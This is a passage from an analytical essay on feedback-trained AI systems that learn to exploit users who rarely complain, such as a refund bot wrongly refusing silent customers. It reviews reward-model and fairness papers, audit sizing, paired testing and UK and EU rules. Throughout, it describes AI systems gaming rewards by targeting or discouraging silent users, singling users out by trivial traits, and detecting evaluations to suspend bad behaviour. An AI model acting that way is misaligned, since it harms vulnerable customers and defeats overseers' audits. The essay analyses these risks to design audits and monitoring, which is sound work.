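Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can estimate response rates from its dashboard by assuming that about half of its interactions are good. If 5% of all interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, users must then rate 10% of good interactions and 20% of bad ones. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular, because the model uses these rates only as rough guides. But using the rates to calculate the share of good interactions gives 0.05/0.10, or 50%, which is the original assumption, and the same happens with any other dashboard numbers. The estimate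 will tend toward that assumption unless the response rates come from another source.

A small sample in which people don't choose whether to respond could help estimate how often users stay silent. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes recommender systems that use such a sample to correct their estimated response rates, though these ratings are costly and scarce. To get a similar sample for complaints, a company would need to check some conversations itself.

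### Modeling what users like and when they react

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate preferences and response rates together. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model on actions such as copying a chatbot's answer. A user who copies an answer presumably liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or may just have had no reason to copy it. The method therefore sorts users' responses into four groups:

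| | Inclined to react | Not inclined to react |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Disliked the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

One part of the model estimates p, the chance that a user likes an answer, and another estimates t, the chance that the user is inclined to react. If nobody copied the answer, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

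Suppose a factual answer and a friendly chat reply each have a 60% chance of pleasing the user, but a pleased user has a 90% chance of copying the factual answer and only a 10% chance of copying the chat reply. Suppose also that displeased users never copy. If a user copies neither, there is a 13% chance that the factual answer pleased them and a 57% chance that the chat reply did.

For a copied answer, w is 1. Training then minimizes

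−[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

so an uncopied chat reply counts as 57% liked and 43% disliked. A similar formula trains the estimate of t. The system recalculates w as its estimates change, and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a strong condition because the data contain only the copies, which occur with probability p × t. A copying rate of 6% fits a p of 0.6 and a t of 0.1, or the reverse. The main formulas treat p and t symmetrically, so something else must distinguish them, perhaps what the language model has already learned about good answers or some regularity in the data.

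In experiments, the method did better than its rivals. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's true preferences that each reward model explained. (UltraFeedback's "true" preferences came from GPT-4.)

| Dataset | Counting every uncopied answer as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
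| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers also used the reward models to train a chatbot. With ImplicitRM, it responded safely to 92.6% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 83.8% when uncopied answers counted as disliked.

All of this feedback was simulated. The researchers took datasets with complete judgments and hid some of the judgments, as if users always reacted to answers they liked but reacted only half the time to answers they disliked. They also hid examples at random to control how many liked answers showed any feedback. Real users' silence may follow patterns that are much harder to learn.

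The same structure would fit complaints, with "harmed" in place of "liked". But the proof assumes that once the prompt and answer are known, whether a user reacts is unrelated to what they thought of the answer. For refunds, this means that the people the system harms are no less likely to complain than anyone else in a similar conversation, which is false if the system targets silent users.

### Weights for topics and weights for people

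ImplicitRM estimates t from the prompt and the answer, with no information about the user. It can learn that people seldom copy chat replies, but it gives a vocal user and a silent user the same t if they receive the same answer to the same question. Morandi and Viswanathan's method also corrects for differences between topics rather than between users. They dropped nearly half of the prompts because they didn't fit any topic, which could remove people who phrase their questions unusually.

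In the refund example, every complaint concerns the same topic. If the shop refused all 1,000 customers, 45.2% would complain on average, so a single weight for the topic would be about 2.2. Refusing a silent customer would then change the reward by 1 − 0.02 × 5 × 2.2, or +0.78, barely below the original 0.9. The weight gives the right total if the shop refuses everyone, but not if the system refuses only the silent customers, because their complaints need a weight of 50.

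To remove the incentive to target, the weights must therefore vary with whatever clues the system can use to tell customers apart. If the system can recognize apologetic messages, the shop needs to know c for people who write them. A system that reads whole conversations may find clues that the shop never thought to measure.

A customer's c is hard to estimate from their history, because someone who has placed ten orders and never complained may have had ten good experiences. An accurate estimate would also help a system target silent customers, so the shop would have to use the estimate in calculating the reward without giving it to the system that decides on refunds.

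### Protecting the group with the worst record

Another idea is to train the system to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss, instead of the average loss across everyone. This worst-group training can protect a minority that has little influence on the overall average. But the loss has to reflect how badly each group is doing, and a loss based on complaints will be too low for groups that rarely complain.

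Suppose the system wrongly refuses all 100 silent customers and 10% of the vocal ones. The silent group produces 0.02 complaints per customer and the vocal group 0.05. If complaints are the loss, the vocal customers count as the worst-off group, and training will reduce their errors first. Training won't prioritize the silent customers until the error rate for vocal customers has fallen below 4%, even though the error rate for silent customers is still 100%.

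The problem is worse if the loss also counts the money saved. Refusing the silent customers then gives a loss of 0.02 × 5 − 1 = −0.9 per customer, which is lower than the loss from paying them. The silent customers would appear better off than the vocal ones even if the system never made a mistake with a vocal customer, since the vocal group's loss would then be zero.

The correct weights would fix the ranking, giving one harm per silent customer and 0.1 per vocal customer. But worst-group training would then also depend on the estimate of c, and it is especially sensitive to noise. If none of the 100 silent customers happened to complain, the method would treat them as the best-served group.

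### A fairness term that counts complaints

A fairness rule can have the same weakness if it measures need by the number of complaints. Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, used reinforcement learning to sort complaints to New York's Department of Buildings about problems such as faulty boilers and missing heat. The system decided which ones to escalate, inspect, group together or defer. Its reward included a penalty for treating richer and poorer neighborhoods differently, which in its original form was

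−|n_high/N_high − n_low/N_low|

Here n is the number of correctly escalated complaints from the richer (high) or poorer (low) neighborhoods, and N is the total number of complaints from them.

Suppose each set of neighborhoods has 100 dangerous boilers. Residents of the richer set report 60 of them, and residents of the poorer set report 20. If the system escalates half of the complaints from each, the penalty is zero and the treatment looks equal, even though the city acts on 30 dangerous boilers in the richer neighborhoods and only 10 in the poorer ones.

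Aldridge and colleagues recognize this problem and propose dividing each complaint count by an estimate of how readily residents report. With correct estimates of 60% and 20%, both totals become 100 and the penalty becomes 0.2, the true gap. They base the estimate on repeated reports, citing Liu and colleagues. But their printed formula sets the reporting rate equal to one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates, so more duplicates produce a lower estimated rate, when they should indicate a higher one. As a result, the area that reports more readily gets the larger correction. If 60 of its 100 complaints are duplicates, the formula raises its total to 250, while an area with only 10 duplicates among 100 complaints has its total raised to just 111.

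The study reports that the fairness term brought the system close to equal treatment across income groups, while slowing its work by about 4% to 7%. It presents the corrected fairness term as part of the reward but later lists the correction as the most important extension still to make. The reported equality may therefore be per complaint, and the gap per dangerous boiler could still be large.

In the boiler example, even a perfect correction would add the 80 unreported dangerous boilers in the poorer neighborhoods to the total without giving the city their addresses. The system can escalate at most the 20 complaints it has from those neighborhoods, so it can match the 30 boilers in the richer ones only by escalating fewer complaints there.

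## Audits and limits on what the system may use

The city could find the 80 unreported boilers in the poorer neighborhoods by inspecting buildings that nobody has complained about. Similarly, a company can audit its AI system by having an examiner pick interactions to check, whether or not the user complained. An audit can produce a verdict even for a customer whose chance of complaining, c, is zero, which no weighting of complaints can do.

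### How many interactions to check

If a share h of interactions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n interactions contains at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

When 10% of interactions are harmful, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. When 2% are harmful, it takes about 150 checks to reach a 95% chance. These numbers are nearly the same whether a company has two thousand conversations or two million.

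An audit's chance of finding harmful cases depends on how well the auditor recognizes them. In the first example, an auditor who recognizes only half of them has a 79% chance of finding at least one.

Measuring the rate of harm takes far more checks than finding one case. If an auditor finds three harmful interactions in 30, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 checks. Finding no harm in 30 checks is only mildly reassuring, since that would happen 5% of the time even if 9.5% of interactions were harmful.

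A small sample also reveals little about who is harmed. If the refund system wrongly refuses all 100 silent customers and pays the 900 vocal ones, a sample of 30 will contain about three of those refusals. The auditor would learn that something is wrong but might not see what those three customers have in common.

### Audits as a deterrent

Refusing a silent customer adds 0.9 to the reward in the refund example. Suppose the shop audits a share a of all cases and subtracts M points for each wrongful refusal it finds. Refusing a silent customer then changes the reward by

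0.9 − aM

This is negative once aM exceeds 0.9, for instance if the shop audits more than 1.8% of cases with a penalty of 50, or more than 9% with a penalty of 10. For customers who never complain, refusal adds 1, so the shop would need to audit more than 2% of cases with a penalty of 50, or more than 10% with a penalty of 10.

The penalty works much like a heavily weighted complaint, except that the shop chooses a and so doesn't have to estimate it. It has the same problem with noise. If the shop audits 2% of cases, there is a 13% chance that it audits none of the 100 silent customers. If the engineers cap large penalties to keep training stable, the shop has to audit more cases to compensate.

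Audits can also stop the system from paying people just because they might complain. Refusing a vocal customer's invalid claim loses the system 0.5 points, so it pays. If the shop also subtracts M points for each wrongful payment it finds, paying is worse than refusing once aM exceeds 0.5. The same audits can therefore make the system less harsh toward silent customers and less generous toward vocal ones.

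All this works only if the audit findings enter the reward. If they only go into a report for managers, refusing silent customers still adds 0.9 to the reward, so training still encourages it. Managers can create some pressure by refusing to release a version that fails its audit, but that affects only the choice between versions.

The auditor must also be able to see the harm. Someone who reads only the transcript of a falsely confirmed booking sees a satisfied traveler, so the auditor needs the booking tool's records as well. If the auditor can't recognize some kind of wrongful refusal, training will favor that kind. A system might talk customers out of their claims before it has to decide them, which is why the sample should include conversations that ended without a decision. (An AI model could do the checking cheaply, but the filters that Williams and colleagues tried had trouble with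 this kind of discouragement.)

### Which interactions to check

A uniform random sample doesn't require the company to guess who is silent, but most of the customers it checks will be vocal. Of 200 random checks in the refund example, only about 20 would concern silent customers. The shop could instead check 100 customers from each group and weight the results by the groups' true sizes. If the system refused all 100 silent customers and one of the vocal ones, the weighted refusal rate would be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1%, or 10.9%, compared with an unweighted average of 50.5%.

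Audits that focus on customers who rarely complain work less well if the shop is wrong about who those customers are. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could single out users by their favorite color, which no auditor would think to check, so part of the audit sample should always be drawn uniformly at random from all customers. The shop should also keep its list of probably silent customers away from the refund system, which could use it to decide whose refunds to refuse.

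The company could also contact some of the users who gave no feedback. In the earlier example of 2,000 interactions, half went well, but 50 of the 55 ratings were positive. Of the other 1,945 interactions, 950 went well. If the company contacted 100 of these users at random and all of them answered, about 49 would report a good experience. Applying that share to everyone who gave no feedback would give an overall success rate of about 50%, which is correct.

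In practice, many users won't answer. If 60% of the satisfied users reply and 30% of the dissatisfied ones do, the estimate rises to about 66%. That is still better than 91%, but the company should spend its money on contacting a few people repeatedly instead of emailing everyone once. Asking also doesn't help with users who never noticed the problem.

For those users, the company can check what happened later. A month after the conversation, it could look up whether the traveler had a ticket, or whether a customer who dropped a claim had a valid receipt. It could also ask people who liked a piece of advice whether they still do. The delay is a serious drawback for fast training. If a company released a new version every five hours, the length of Cursor's training loop, the model from that conversation would be more than 100 versions old by the time of the check.

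Test accounts give quicker results. The company invents a customer and a claim, so it knows the right answer, but it can only find problems that its testers think of. The system might also behave better when it detects a test. The European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices give the example of a system that learns to detect evaluations and suspends its bad behavior until they end. Audits of real conversations avoid this problem if the company draws its sample after the conversations end, because nothing during a conversation can then indicate whether it will be checked.

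### Combining a few inspections with many complaints

Because audits are expensive and complaints are plentiful, combining them would be useful. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does this for New York, using about 9.6 million reports from residents and one million inspection ratings from 2021 to 2023. The reports covered 139 types of problem, but the inspections covered only five, including street surfaces, parks and rodents.

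The researchers first removed inspections that responded to complaints, because these would have carried the complaints' bias into the inspection data. The rodent data didn't give the reason for each visit, so they kept only inspections made in the same week as many others in the same neighborhood, which were probably part of a scheduled round.

Their model gives each neighborhood a rating r for each type of problem, with lower ratings for worse conditions. The chance that somebody reports the problem in a given week is

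σ(αr + θ·X)

Here X is the neighborhood's demographics, α and θ are numbers that the model learns, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Where an inspector has been, r is known, so the model can learn how much reporting depends on conditions and on who lives there. Elsewhere the model predicts r from what it has learned about adjacent neighborhoods and related problems. If the city never inspects a type of problem, the model assumes that people report it as they report the inspected types on average.

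Balachandar and colleagues trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six. Its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the inspectors' ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model trained on reports alone. The reports-only model was better at predicting reports, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24. A city that chose between the models by how well they predicted reports would therefore have picked the one that was worse at predicting inspectors' ratings.

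The inspections improved the predictions much more than adding reports did. For four of the five types, reports contributed little even when the researchers discarded many of the ratings. For the fifth, rodents, reports kept the predictions useful as inspections became scarce. This may not hold elsewhere, since the researchers cite a study from Washington, D.C., in which residents' reports predicted the results of rodent inspections poorly. A company would therefore need some audits to find out whether its complaints contain useful information about a given problem.

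It would also be risky to audit refunds and assume that users report bad medical advice in the same way. The researchers could test inferences from audited problems to unaudited ones only with artificial ratings that fit their model's assumptions.

An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023), estimated where New York's streets had flooded without using inspections. It assumed that neighboring areas tend to flood together, so an area with no reports probably flooded if all its neighbors had reports.

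The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a flood when c, the share of floods that residents report, is higher. Suppose an area has a 92% chance of having flooded, based on its neighbors, but nobody has reported a flood there. If residents report 90% of floods, the chance falls to 53%. If they report only 20%, it falls only to 90%, because most floods there would go unreported anyway.

Agostini and colleagues tested the model on the aftermath of Hurricane Ida in 2021. The model used reports from roughly the first four hours to predict which areas would report floods over the following days, and it did better than simpler methods. It also spread inspections more evenly across different parts of the population. But the later reports came from the same residents as the earlier ones, so this test can't show whether the model finds floods that nobody reports.

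The approach might work for a faulty help article, where one customer's complaint suggests that other readers had the same problem. It would work badly if the system targets silent customers. The customers most similar to a wrongly refused silent customer are also silent, so if the system refuses all of them, hardly any will complain.

### Keeping information from the system

A company can also make targeting harder by withholding information the system would need to tell silent customers from vocal ones, such as past complaints, account notes and memories of earlier conversations. In the refund example, a system that cannot tell them apart pays everyone. This protects silent customers only while enough of the others are vocal, and it does nothing about neglect.

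The customer's own message is harder to withhold from the system, and experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that its wording can be enough of a clue. Deleting a field labelled "age" achieves little if the system can infer much the same information from the spelling and greeting.

A company could split the work between two models. The first would turn the customer's message into a form with the order number, the date and the reason for the claim. The second would decide the claim from the form alone, so it would never see an apologetic tone. But if the first model were also rewarded for money saved on claims, it could learn to leave out the strongest part of a timid customer's claim, so its reward should depend only on whether the form is accurate. Details on the form, such as the delivery address, might still reveal that some customers are unlikely to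 complain.

Withholding information about users can make a system less helpful to them. A pharmacist and a worried parent may need different answers to the same question about a medicine, and a user who mentioned an allergy last week would like the system to remember it. Regulators sometimes want companies to use such information. In its 2025 review, the FCA praised banks for keeping central records of customers' needs, so that people didn't have to explain a bereavement repeatedly, and for using AI to spot signs of vulnerability. A note about a bereavement can get a customer more patient service, but a refund system could also use it to identify a customer who is too exhausted to argue.

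One compromise is to let a customer's traits affect how the system explains a decision but not what the customer receives. This is fairly easy for refunds, where the shop's rules determine who is entitled to what, but much harder for advice, because the explanation is what the customer receives.

### Comparing answers to different users

A company can test for targeting directly by giving the system the same request from users who differ in one respect. Williams and colleagues did this by changing only the character traits in a user's notes. For refunds, the company could send the same valid claim in a confident message and then in an apologetic one, or attach memories of a customer who complains often and then of one who never does.

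A few pairs are enough to detect a large difference, such as a system that refunds every confident customer and refuses every apologetic one. Smaller differences require more conversations. If one kind of customer gets a refund 58% of the time and the other 50%, the company needs about 600 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company can run 1,200 conversations with its own chatbot in an afternoon, whereas Slough needed actresses to find a gap of that size among Colombian officials.

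The tester has to decide which differences in the system's replies matter. A beginner can reasonably get simpler words but not a smaller refund. The test messages must also differ only in the intended way, which is hard if a language model rewrites them and leaves traces of its own style.

The conversations also need to continue past the first reply, to catch a system that refuses everyone and then pays those who object. Two simulated customers need to make the same valid claim, with one accepting the refusal and the other arguing. If only the customer who argues is paid, the system rewards persistence.

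### Using complaints only for monitoring

A more drastic option is to remove complaint signals from the reward and use them only to monitor the system. Training then gives the system no reason to hide problems from people likely to complain. The complaint rate also becomes a more trustworthy measure, because training no longer tries to lower it. (It will lose some of that value if the company still chooses its releases by complaint rate.)

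But without complaints in the reward, the refund system would save 1 per refusal with no penalty, so it would learn to refuse everyone, including vocal customers. The company would have to either remove the savings from the reward too or use audits to supply a penalty. Auditing slightly more than 2% of cases with a penalty of 50 would be enough, and it would protect vocal and silent customers equally.

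### Pooling individual reports

Complaints can still reveal problems that no auditor had thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that collect people's reports about a particular AI product, look for patterns as the reports arrive, and trigger action when they find one. The developer, a hospital that uses the product, a government body or an activist group could run such a system.

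They point out that something like this happened informally with the flattering version of GPT-4o, when users posted examples on Twitter and the most striking ones spread. The flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. A fault that affects a small group in a dull way is unlikely to get the same attention, so they argue for a more systematic method.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a related paper by some of the same researchers, uses a statistical test that flags a group when its share of the reports is well above its share of the population. The researchers ran the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 between late February and late April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how over-represented a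 group had to be.

To conclude that a flagged group suffers more harm, an analyst must set an upper limit on how much of the difference could come from a greater readiness to report. For example, suppose a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average. Its members then suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 / 1.25).

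However, the test can easily miss silent users. Suppose the refund system wrongly refuses all 100 silent customers and 90 of the 900 vocal ones. The silent customers suffer 53% of the wrongful refusals but send about two of the 47 complaints, or 4%. Since they are 10% of the customers, they look under-represented among those harmed, and more reports in the same proportions would only make this false result look more certain.

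Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may not report if it is too much trouble or if they don't know they can. Publicity and a simple form would help. Seeing that others have reported the same thing might encourage people who aren't sure their experience counts as harm, and evidence that reports lead to changes might persuade some of the many who think complaining is pointless. All of these measures would probably have the most effect on people who were already close to complaining.

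Letting others report on a silent user's behalf may be more useful. Manufacturers and health professionals must report certain problems to the vaccine database, so it doesn't rely on patients alone. The proposal by Dai and colleagues likewise allows for reports from users' friends and families, or from clinicians who work with an AI tool. A daughter who reads her father's conversation with an insurer's chatbot may notice a wrongful refusal that he accepted. This doesn't help people who have nobody else to notice such problems.

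### What regulators require

The UK's Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, comes close to requiring audits. Financial firms must monitor their customers' outcomes, identify groups with poor outcomes and find out why. They should act when one group does worse than another with the same product. Because the rule concerns results, it covers neglect as well as targeting, and nobody has to prove what the system learned or why. A firm that outsources its customer service remains responsible for checking it.

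The FCA examined how 29 firms monitored outcomes and reported in March 2025 that most could not show that they did it effectively for vulnerable customers. Many measured what was easy to measure, such as whether staff had followed the firm's procedures on calls, even though a customer may still give up when staff follow every procedure.

The FCA's example of better practice is a mortgage broker that combines several of the methods above. It checks the quality of its advice, reviews applications from vulnerable customers separately, interviews customers, and tracks how many applications go through, which doesn't require anyone to complain. The Duty applies only to financial services, though, and the guidance sets no minimum number of cases to check.

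The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and bans certain practices outright. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, four conditions must all hold:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation.
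- Its aim or effect is to distort a person's behavior substantially.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Violations of Article 5 carry fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance, two lawyers who analyzed the Commission's guidelines. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes additions to the article that took effect on December 2, 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material.

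A company can break the ban without meaning to, because the system's effect is enough. In its guidelines, the European Commission says something similar about the neighboring ban on manipulation and deception in Article 5(1)(a), and mentions that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Something close to this happened with the therapy chatbot. Incidental manipulation doesn't violate the manipulation ban if the company has taken suitable precautions, so companies that train on user reactions have a legal reason to audit.

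However, the list of vulnerabilities does not include a tendency not to complain. A 78-year-old who doesn't complain because of failing eyesight may be covered, but a busy 40-year-old who doesn't complain because they expect no result is not. The ban on manipulation protects people outside the listed groups, but only against subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a simple wrongful refusal may involve none of these.

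The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is even less likely to cover neglect. According to a Mondaq article, systems that unintentionally disadvantage poorer people because of biased training data don't automatically fall under it. Targeting that a system learned from its reward is harder to classify, because the company may not have intended it either, but the system's behavior does depend on who the person is.

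The requirement of significant harm may exclude much of what customer-service systems do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the assessment takes into account how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One wrongly refused $40 refund would probably not qualify, but a hundred thousand such refusals, all affecting pensioners, might.
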